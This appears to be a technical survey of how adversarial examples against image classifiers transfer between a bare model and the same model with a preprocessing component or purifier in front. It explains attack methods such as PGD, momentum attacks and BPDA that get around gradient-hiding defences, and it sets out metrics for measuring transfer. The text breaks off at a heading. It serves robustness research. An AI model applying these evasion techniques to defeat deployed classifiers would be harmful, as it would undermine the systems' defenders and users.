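# How adversarial examples transfer between a model and the same model with a component in front of it

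## Adversarial examples, black-box attacks and components placed before a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. An input that fools one model often fools others, even when they have a different architecture or learned from different data. Researchers call this transfer. Transfer lets an attacker prepare an attack on a model they hold and use it against one they cannot inspect.

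A classifier in a working product seldom receives a picture as the user sent it. A program may shrink or compress the picture first, or a denoiser may try to clean it. An attacker may have access to the classifier but know nothing about the step in front of it, or may have access only to the two together. An adversarial example made against the classifier alone can fail to transfer to the combination, and vice versa.

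### A small change and its budget

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a faint pattern of noise was added to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees the same panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (reported in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The noise moved each value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

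Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. Papers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so ε = 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Some papers instead limit the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm). A targeted attack is harder because the attacker must make the classifier output a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

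Results at different budgets are not comparable. Studies of transfer often use 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a change this large can make a classifier fail simply by degrading the image, so they use 4/255 as their main setting.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect using a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n even when the budget ε stays fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the total.

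### Attacks that use gradients, and attacks that use queries

An attacker who holds a model can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes it more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

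x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the loss. It takes one step and costs about as much as one step of training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. A person can see a change that large, though the digits stay readable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

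xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD became the standard benchmark for defences.

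A strong attack on one model can still transfer badly. Repeated steps tend to fit the peculiarities of the model that supplies the gradients, in the way that a network can overfit its training data. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this with the momentum iterative method (MIM), in effect PGD with a memory. MIM keeps a running total of past gradients,

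gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

and steps in the direction of that total, so that one odd gradient has less influence. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and the division puts the gradients of different steps on the same scale. Dong and colleagues made examples on the classifier Inception v3 and tried them on its relative Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Repeated steps without momentum raised the first figure to 100% and lowered the second to 22.8%. MIM kept the 100% and reached 48.8% on Inception v4.

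Without the model's parameters, an attacker cannot compute these gradients but may be able to estimate them from queries. If the model returns a confidence score for each label, the attacker can change an input slightly, resubmit it and measure how much the scores change. Repeating this in many directions gives an approximate gradient.

An attacker gets much less information from a model that returns only its top label, but Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the label alone can be enough to find adversarial examples. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model already labels differently from the original picture. It then tries small random moves toward the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers until it looks like the original. On standard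 image sets, the final perturbations were about as small as those of good gradient attacks.

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that black-box attacks that rely on queries typically need thousands of them to produce one adversarial example. The number varies widely with the setting. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that attacks often need fewer than 100 queries when they see every score and accept any wrong label. For targeted attacks that see only the top score, they set a limit of 100,000 queries in their own experiment.

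### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the target's parameters and can run FGSM, PGD or MIM on it directly. The black-box setting covers every case where the attacker has less access, and Suya and colleagues divide it by what the target returns. Some services return scores, either for all labels or, like Google's Cloud Vision, for the few most likely ones. Others return only a label, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition program. In the most restrictive case, the attacker has no access to the target before the real attempt, as may happen when someone writes malware to get past a stranger's scanner.

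Transfer matters in all of these black-box settings. The attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a model whose parameters they have, and sends it to the target. The attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the target. All the computation happens on the attacker's own machine, so the target may receive only a single ordinary-looking request. Sending thousands of near-identical requests costs money, runs into rate limits and is easier for a defender to notice. Transfer is almost the only option for an attacker with no access at all. An attacker with query access can use the surrogate's example as the starting point of a shorter search.

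Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, assume that the likely attacker relies on transfer. This attacker downloads a public model trained for the same task, but cannot train a model or run a query attack. Keeping parameters secret, returning only labels and monitoring traffic do not stop an adversarial example made on someone else's model. They tested 24 public models as surrogates with 11 attack algorithms on each of three image collections. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an undefended classifier was right 80.4% of the time on clean images and 0% of the time under the strongest pairing of surrogate and attack.

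That is a worst case, and a typical transfer attack succeeds far less often. Wang and colleagues ran plain PGD on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a budget of 4/255. The examples fooled ResNet-50 every time but fooled three other undefended classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. The best of the seven attacks they compared reached 14.3%. The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. At 16/255, PGD examples transferred 6.2% of the time from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% of the time from a classifier trained to resist attacks. Measuring against the strongest pairing in *PUBDEF* therefore assumes quite a lot in the attacker's favor, because an attacker with no access to the target has no direct way to find out which pairing is strongest.

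### Placing a component in front

So far, the target has been a bare classifier. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2020) provides notation for a classifier with a component in front of it. M is the bare model, P is the component, and T = M∘P is the augmented model, which applies P first, so T(x) = M(P(x)). P takes an image and returns an image, and can be a neural network, a filter or a few lines of resizing code.

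The most common reason to put a component P before a model M is that M needs inputs of a fixed size. Real images vary in size, so, as *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* points out, a scaling algorithm resizes them before they reach the model. Cropping and JPEG compression are just as routine. People add these steps for convenience rather than security, but the steps still hinder attackers. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that one such step can make label-only query attacks up to seven times less effective.

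A defender may also add P to clean the input. Such a component, called a purifier, is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation and pass on something close to the original picture. Purifiers range from simple blurring to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

Bernhard and colleagues use P to mislead the attacker. Their P is a small network trained so that T still gives the same answers as M on clean pictures, but the changes that fool T either have little effect on M or push it towards a different wrong label. Their paper compares P to a honeypot, a decoy machine that network administrators set up to occupy intruders.

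Regardless of why P is used, the attacker's budget applies to x, the input image to P. M receives P(x + δ), which may differ from P(x) by much more or much less than ε, and in different places from δ. A perturbation that works against M may not work against T, and vice versa. Whether an attack transfers therefore has at least three meanings when P is present.

**From M to T (bare-to-augmented).** The attacker has downloaded a public classifier M, and an online service runs the same classifier behind a component P, such as a resizing step or a purifier. The attacker makes the example on M and hopes it still fools M after passing through P. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests purifiers this way. It attacks a bare ResNet-50 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, then passes the images through a purifier and a classifier. Because the attack doesn't account for the purifier, a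 good score shows only that the purifier stops attackers who don't know about it or ignore it, not how it would fare against one who plans for it.

**From T to M (augmented-to-bare).** The attacker can study only the augmented model T but wants to fool the bare model M. This can happen when a company deploys the same trained model in several products and protects them differently. In the set-up of Bernhard and colleagues, the attacker can query T without limit and see its scores, while M stays hidden. The defender wants transfer in this direction to fail. An attacker can also create this situation by putting their own P in front of a surrogate model, in which case they want the transfer to succeed. Many transfer attacks vary or transform the image while computing gradients, in the hope that the result will depend less on one particular model.

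**From one augmented model to another.** The attacker knows the general type of defence the target uses but not the specific one, and therefore builds a pipeline M∘P₁ from a published purifier and attacks that. The target is M∘P₂, where P₂ is a private purifier. Wang and colleagues study this case with the same ResNet-50 behind every purifier, so that any difference in transfer comes from the purifiers alone. This also gives the attacker the target's exact M, which a real attacker might not have.

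Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose P blurs the picture. A fine-grained pattern made on M may vanish in the blur and so fail to transfer to T. A pattern made on T has to be coarse enough to get through the blur, and M may still react to it without the blur.

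## Why a front component changes what transfers

A gradient attack on T changes the pixels of x, but M only ever receives P(x). The attacker therefore has to work out how M's loss depends on the image M receives, and then how that image depends on x. Let J_M and J_T be the losses of the two models, so that J_T(x, y) = J_M(P(x), y), and let g_M and g_T be the gradients of these losses with respect to the input. The chain rule gives

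g_T(x) = DP(x)ᵀ · g_M(P(x))

Here DP(x) is the Jacobian of P at x, a matrix with one row for each output pixel and one column for each input pixel. Each entry is the rate at which an output pixel changes with an input pixel. The transpose (ᵀ) swaps rows and columns, so multiplying by it converts M's gradient with respect to the pixels M receives into a gradient with respect to the pixels the attacker controls.

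An attacker who holds only M uses g_M(x). The gradient of T is instead M's gradient at P(x), multiplied by P's transposed Jacobian. If P blurs the picture, this multiplication blurs the gradient too, and its fine-grained parts largely cancel out. If P shrinks the picture by keeping every second pixel, the Jacobian's columns for the discarded pixels are all zeros, so an attack on T does not change those pixels. The two gradients are guaranteed to agree everywhere only when P is the identity, which returns its input unchanged.

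### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turn this comparison into a measure. They treat the target's loss near x as a straight line, so that a perturbation δ raises it by δ · g_target(x). If ε limits the overall (ℓ2) size of the change, the best perturbation on the surrogate is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

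ε · ‖g_target‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients and

cos θ = (g_surrogate · g_target) / (‖g_surrogate‖₂ ‖g_target‖₂).

This is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. When it is negative, the attack on the surrogate makes the target more likely to be right. A white-box attack on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_target‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

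The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the size of the target's gradient depends on which model is the target. A component P that makes T less sensitive to its input therefore weakens attacks from M to T without weakening those from T to M. The usual limit on how much each pixel can change adds another asymmetry. With the sign step of FGSM, the target's loss rises by ε times the sum of sign(g_surrogate) · g_target over all pixels, and swapping the two models generally changes that sum.

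Experiments support alignment as a guide to transfer, though an incomplete one. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) measured the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on clean images and found that, for every pair of models, higher similarity went with lower accuracy on the attacked images. But after a certain point in training, surrogates became worse at producing transferable examples, while their gradient similarity often hardly fell. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) followed the two gradients along the path of an attack and found that they could drift further apart after the first few steps, so a cosine measured at the clean image is a poor guide to the later steps of PGD.

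Low alignment does not guarantee low transfer either. *TRS* (2021) points out that two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that lie very close together. The paper proves an upper bound on transfer that is low only if the gradients are dissimilar, both models are smooth (their gradients change slowly as the input changes), and the budget is small. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) splits the bound so that each model has its own smoothness and gradient size. This suits the comparison of M with T, since adding P changes only T's. A component that rounds pixel values makes T jagged, so the bound guarantees very little.

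The gradient is also only one of many directions that can fool a model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial examples fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions and that two models share a significant fraction of it. A front component that turns the gradient away from M's may therefore leave much of that shared region in place. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer at all, so in principle a defender might stop transfer to a model that remains vulnerable to direct attack.

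### An example with two pixels

Suppose M labels a two-pixel image x by the sign of the score w · x, where w = (3, −1). The image is x = (0.9, 0.9), the correct label is positive, and each pixel may change by at most ε = 1. The clean score is 3 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.8.

To fool M, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which gives (−0.1, 1.9) and a score of −2.2. If P replaces both pixels with their average, the score of T is x₁ + x₂, which is again 1.8 on the clean image. It is still 1.8 on the example made against M, because one pixel went down by as much as the other went up. To fool T, the attacker has to lower both pixels, which gives (−0.1, −0.1) and a score of −0.2. M's score on this image is also −0.2, so the image fools both models.

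If P instead swaps the two pixels, T computes 3x₂ − x₁. M and T make the same prediction on any clean image whose two pixels are equal, so such images cannot be used to tell them apart. The adversarial example made on T is (1.9, −0.1), which is the one made on M with its pixels swapped, and neither example transfers to the other model.

| What P does | Made on M: score on M | Made on M: score on T | Made on T: score on T | Made on T: score on M |
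|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Averages the pixels | −2.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Swaps the pixels | −2.2 | 5.8 | −2.2 | 5.8 |

The chain rule explains both rows. Averaging turns M's gradient direction from (3, −1) into (1, 1), and the cosine between the two is about 0.45. Swapping turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), and the cosine is −0.6, so an attack on either model makes the other more confident in the right answer.

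With averaging, the cosine is positive, but transfer works only from T to M. The sign step is part of the reason, since it discards the information that M's first weight is three times as large as its second. But the asymmetry remains without it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the example made on M lowers T's score only to about 0.85, while the one made on T lowers M's to about −0.32. T is less sensitive to its input than M is, so the same alignment lowers T's score less.

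This example proves that one-way transfer and complete failure are both possible with an ordinary-looking P, but it can't be used to estimate how often either happens in practice. It also isn't evidence about deep networks, because M is linear here, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the straight-line approximation is exact.

### Attacking a component that has no usable gradient

The chain rule requires a Jacobian, and many front components do not have a useful one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The true gradient is then zero or undefined, so PGD on T cannot use it to choose a step.

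Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real P and then through M, but replaces P with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity. It replaces the Jacobian with a table that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that

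g_T(x) ≈ g_M(P(x)).

The attacker takes M's gradient at the processed image and uses it to change the original image. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors can average out. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven depended on hiding or spoiling gradients. With BPDA and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

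Keeping the real P in the forward pass matters. An attacker who replaces it with the identity in both passes is attacking M alone and relying on the result to transfer to T. Athalye and colleagues report that using a stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another. M's gradients can therefore be used to break T even when finished adversarial examples from M do not transfer to it, provided the attacker can run each step's input through the real P.

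Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used BPDA to attack Pixel Deflection, a defence that randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the picture. At a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. They also attacked a neural network denoiser. Because this denoiser has an ordinary gradient, they needed no approximation, and plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together also reduced accuracy to 0%.

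The identity is a good stand-in only if P(x) stays close to x. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that it is often good enough for denoising layers. For BPDA to work, P has to resemble the identity throughout the region in which the attacker can move x, not only on clean images. In particular, it has to preserve the attacker's changes. The averaging component from the two-pixel example does not. It returns (0.9, 0.9) unchanged, so it looks like the identity there, and BPDA uses M's gradient to step to (−0.1, 1.9). P turns this back into (0.9, 0.9), so the score of T is still 1.8, the next gradient is the same as the last, and the attack never makes progress.

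Purifiers are hard to approximate with the identity. A perfect purifier would return the same picture for x and x + δ, so its Jacobian would be close to zero in the directions that matter to the attacker. Attackers still sometimes substitute the identity for a diffusion purifier's Jacobian. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that they do so because the exact gradient takes a lot of time and memory to compute. Wang and colleagues call BPDA with the identity ineffective against such purifiers.

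A defender can also break the assumption on purpose. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) ran BPDA against six earlier preprocessing defences, and after 50 rounds the classifier's accuracy was below 5% with five of them. Components that randomly moved the image much further from the original resisted the attack far better. However, that result applies to only one approximation. An attacker can choose a stand-in that resembles P more closely, and can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

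Hidden gradients can also distort a comparison between the two directions of transfer. Someone who attacks T directly knows more than someone who attacks M and relies on transfer, so the direct attack should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when examples made on M fool T more often than examples made on T itself. In that case, P is probably hiding a usable gradient, and the apparent robustness of T reflects a weak attack.

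### Robust and non-robust features

Gradients describe how two models respond near one image, but they do not explain why separately trained models should respond alike. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the models have learned the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is ρ-useful if

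E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it remains so under the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

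To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label they had chosen, then recorded that label as correct. In one version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so what a person could see in the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong class. A new classifier trained only on these pictures was still right on 43.7% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 10% for random guessing. When they chose the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must have carried information that is useful for classifying unaltered pictures.

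They then trained five different architectures on the set with the fixed rule, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set. Shared non-robust features would produce this pattern, but it is a correlation across five architectures, and architectures that learn well from ResNet-50's perturbations may resemble ResNet-50 in other ways.

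Bernhard and colleagues apply the account to a front component. If M relies on a feature f, then T relies on f∘P, the same feature computed after P has changed the image. An attack on T succeeds by flipping f∘P, and the two outcomes for which they train their own P correspond to two cases:

- **f is robust.** The perturbation flips f∘P but is too weak to flip f directly, so M still gives the right label. For this to happen, P has to enlarge the perturbation or turn it into a change that the attacker could not have made within the budget.
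- **f is non-robust but flips toward another class.** M is wrong as well, but gives a different wrong label from T. A defender who can see both outputs can notice the disagreement.

The account predicts that examples will transfer unless P changes how M's features respond to the pixels, because T contains M and uses those features. It also predicts that two models fooled through the same feature will tend to make the same mistake. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had already observed this tendency between separate classifiers, even with 1,000 labels to choose from.

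The two cases do not cover everything. When P swaps the pixels in the two-pixel example, M's score is non-robust, since a change of 1 per pixel can reverse it. M still classifies the example made on T correctly, because that particular change raises its score. A correct answer from M therefore does not show that M relied on a robust feature, since M may have used a non-robust feature that this perturbation did not push toward the wrong class. Telling the two explanations apart requires attacking M directly with the same budget or measuring the features.

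Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) identify "adversarial bugs", examples that exploit a blind spot in one trained network instead of a pattern in the data. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measure how much an example changes the copies' outputs. If the outputs hardly change, they classify the example as a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful examples at small perturbation budgets were bugs, while most examples at larger budgets manipulated features.

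One of their tests in effect placed a component in front of M. They randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and colour-shifted adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label about 95% of the time. About 86% of the examples they had deliberately made non-transferable went back to the original label. So even a mild front component can undo bug-based examples while leaving feature-based ones intact. But the classifier was trained on these same changes, and an unfamiliar P might disturb both kinds.

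Researchers also still disagree about the status of non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes later work finding that only some of them drive adversarial predictions, and other work arguing that they are useful only to models trained on labelled data. The non-robust features account also gives no way to calculate in advance which features a given front component P will protect. Gradient alignment does give a number, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to apply to random or non-differentiable components, and propose sensitivity maps instead.

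### Shared architecture, pretraining and data

If transfer depends on what two models have in common, some shared properties should matter more than others. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* on 60 classifiers that label pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They combined six backbones (underlying networks, such as ResNet-34) with two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition, and five training sets, one for each of four types of manipulation and one covering all four.

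For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, within a budget of 8/255, so that the detector would accept them as real, then tested the results on the other 59. One attack was a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes. The other, CW-EOT, optimises the example while randomly rotating, shifting, scaling and adding noise to the image. Both fooled the surrogate, the detector used to craft the example, more than 99% of the time on average, so weak attacks do not explain the failures to transfer. To isolate the effect of each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, while holding the other relevant properties fixed.

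| Property shared by surrogate and target | Added success with AutoAttack (percentage points) | Added success with CW-EOT (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family, but different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The best predictor of transfer depends on the attack. For AutoAttack, it is the backbone by a wide margin, but for CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both matter more than the backbone. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone may react alike to small local changes, while models trained on the same data may learn the same non-robust cues. This explanation is untested because they did not measure gradients or features. They also trained each detector only once, so chance differences between training runs may affect the figures.

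CW-EOT somewhat resembles an attack on M∘P, where P is a random change to the image. It transferred more often than AutoAttack, with an average success rate of 19.5% against 7.2%, which is the result attackers hope for when they transform the image while computing gradients. But the two attacks also optimise different losses, and CW-EOT aims for an extra margin of confidence, so the random changes may not explain the whole difference.

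An attacker could also do better than these averages by choosing a good surrogate. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any permitted surrogate and either attack fooled the target. Even after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images, the average success rate was 64.5%. An attacker would need feedback from the target to find the right example for each image, so this is an upper limit for that pool of surrogates.

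None of these pairs consists of a model and the same model behind a front component. M and M∘P share their backbone, pretraining and training data, so this evidence suggests that examples should transfer between them unusually well. If they do not, P is the likely cause. However, a shared architecture alone does not guarantee transfer. Wang and colleagues found weak transfer between an ordinary classifier and a robustly trained one with the same architecture.

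## How transfer between the two models is measured

M may classify an example made on T correctly, give it the same wrong label as T does, or give it a different wrong label. Measures of transfer differ in which of these outcomes they count as transfer and which inputs they include in the denominator, so one experiment can produce quite different figures.

### Disagreement and inefficient examples

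Bernhard and colleagues define two rates for examples made on T. Let X′ be the set of attacked inputs, x′ one of them and y its correct label, and let # stand for the number of inputs in X′ that meet a condition. The disagreement rate and the inefficient adversarial examples rate are

DR = #{T(x′) ≠ y and M(x′) ≠ T(x′)} / #{T(x′) ≠ y}

IAR = #{T(x′) ≠ y and M(x′) = y} / #{T(x′) ≠ y}

DR and IAR are both shares of the inputs that fool T. DR is the share on which M gives a different label from T, and IAR is the share that M still classifies correctly. A defender who wants attacks on T to fail against M wants both to be high.

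IAR cannot exceed DR, because T and M give different labels whenever T is wrong and M is right. The difference, DR − IAR, is the share of examples on which M gives a wrong label different from T's. With only two possible labels, only one label is wrong for each example, so the two rates are equal.

Subtracting each rate from 1 measures the attack's success. 1 − IAR is the share of examples fooling T that also fool M, which *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls the untargeted transfer rate. 1 − DR is the share of examples fooling T to which M gives the same wrong label as T. This resembles the paper's targeted transfer rate, except that the paper's attacker chose the wrong label in advance, while 1 − DR counts whatever wrong label T gave.

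*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many studies record only whether the second model was wrong, not which class it chose. The class matters to a defender who compares the two outputs, but not to an attacker who only needs M to be wrong. DR also depends on the number of labels. ImageNet has 1,000, including many dog breeds, so T and M disagree if they both mistake a cat for a dog but name different breeds. This makes DR on ImageNet hard to compare with DR on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

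### An example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose an attacker makes adversarial examples on T from 1,000 images, and 800 of them fool T.

| | M is right | M gives T's wrong label | M gives another wrong label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T is wrong | 480 | 200 | 120 | 800 |
| T is right | 190 | – | 10 | 200 |

DR is (480 + 120) / 800 = 0.75 and IAR is 480 / 800 = 0.60. So 40% of the examples that fool T also fool M, and 25% cause M to give the same wrong answer as T.

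Adversarial accuracy (AC) divides by all the attacked inputs instead:

AC_M = #{M(x′) = y} / |X′|

AC_MoP = #{T(x′) = y} / |X′|

where |X′| is the size of the whole set. Here AC_MoP is 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 and AC_M is (480 + 190) / 1,000 = 0.67. AC_M is higher than IAR because it includes the 190 inputs on which M was right and the attack had already failed against T.

AC_M suits a product that contains only M. If the defender runs both models on every input, they can also treat a disagreement as a sign of attack. For this case Bernhard and colleagues use detection adversarial accuracy (DAC), the share of attacked inputs that M classifies correctly or that the disagreement exposes:

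DAC = 1 − #{M(x′) = T(x′) and M(x′) ≠ y} / |X′|

Only the 200 inputs on which both models give the same wrong label go undetected, so DAC is 0.80. The ten inputs that fool M but not T count as detected.

DAC follows from DR and the attack's success against T. If M is wrong and agrees with T, then T is wrong too, so every input that gets through is one that fools T. Let F = 1 − AC_MoP be the rate at which the attack fools T. M repeats T's mistake on a share 1 − DR of those inputs, so

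1 − DAC = (1 − DR) · F

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, which matches the direct count. M's total error needs one more term, because some inputs fool M without fooling T. If R is their share of all inputs, then

1 − AC_M = (1 − IAR) · F + R

or 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.33.

When the attack fools T every time, F is 1 and R is 0, so DAC equals DR and AC_M equals IAR. Many of the defence results in the luring study are close to this case, since the attacks leave T with almost no accuracy. The study's MIM-W rows give the worst result for the defender among four gradient attacks. The AC_M and DAC in one of these rows may come from different attacks, so a reader can't safely combine them as if they described one set of examples.

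### Failed attacks, selected examples and clean errors

DR and IAR count only the inputs on which the attack fooled T. Suppose a weaker attack fools T on only 80 of the 1,000 inputs, and M is right on 48 of them, repeats T's mistake on 20 and gives a different wrong label on 12. DR and IAR are still 0.75 and 0.60, but DAC rises to 0.98, even though neither M nor P has changed. DR and IAR are also both much less precise with fewer examples. By the usual formula, the 95% margin of error on IAR is about 3 percentage points with 800 examples and about 11 with 80.

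A weak attack can also raise DR and IAR. M may still correctly classify an example that barely crosses T's decision boundary, when a few more steps would have fooled both models. Suya and colleagues found that attacks reached 100% success on the surrogate almost immediately, while success on the target often kept rising long after. One targeted attack on the classifier DenseNet201 went from below 20% success to nearly 80% when they ran it long enough. But more steps do not always help. Against a robustly trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the surrogate kept increasing.

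An attacker with no access to the target therefore has no reliable signal for when to stop. Researchers do have access, and Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success on the target levels off. In their defence tests, Bernhard and colleagues tuned the attacks to give the lowest AC_M and DAC, and they turned off early stopping in one query attack because stopping early produced examples that transferred less well.

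Their measurements of DR and IAR have a different problem, which is that the luring network's scores can depend on the networks it is compared with. They compare it with three other front networks and keep only examples that fool all four augmented models. This holds every network to the same standard, but it also drops an example made on one network if the attack failed on another. In the 1,000-input example, suppose this rule removes 200 of the 800 examples that fool T. If M was right on all 200, IAR falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and DR from 0.75 to 0.67. If M made the same mistake as T on all 200, IAR rises to 0.80 and DR to 1. The real effect is probably much smaller than either extreme, but its direction is unknown.

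Another difficulty is that classifiers make mistakes without any attack. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Bernhard and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.3% for M and 85.3% for T, the augmented model with the luring network. Both are right on 82.2% of the images. An attack that changed nothing would appear to fool T on 14.7% of all test images. On 7.1% of all test images, M is right and T is wrong, so the IAR of this attack would be about 0.48.

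The defence tests avoid this by attacking 1,000 correctly classified images, but then DAC does not measure false alarms. The same accuracies imply that M and T disagree on at least 10.2% of clean test images (7.1% where only M is right and 3.1% where only T is right), and a system that rejected every input on which they disagreed would reject all of these. A front component that scrambled every picture could have a high DAC and still be useless. DAC should therefore be reported with the rate of disagreement on clean images.

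Papers commonly exclude clean errors, which are images the target misclassifies without an attack, in one of two ways. Mamede and colleagues divide by the number of images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Each target is then tested on a different set of images, and the set may be easier for a less accurate target. Wang and colleagues instead use 500 images that every surrogate and target in the comparison classifies correctly. This tests all targets on the same images, but it leaves out any image that is difficult for even one of them.

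Wang and colleagues may not have applied this rule to every test. They report clean accuracies between 87.0% and 97.8% for the purifiers, but accuracy should be 100% on a set that every system classifies correctly. Random variation between runs might explain the gap for some purifiers, but not for the lowest figure, which comes from a simple averaging filter with no randomness. If the clean and attacked figures come from the same images, up to 13 percentage points of any attack's success against that filter could come from images that were misclassified even without the attack.

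### Transfer success rates

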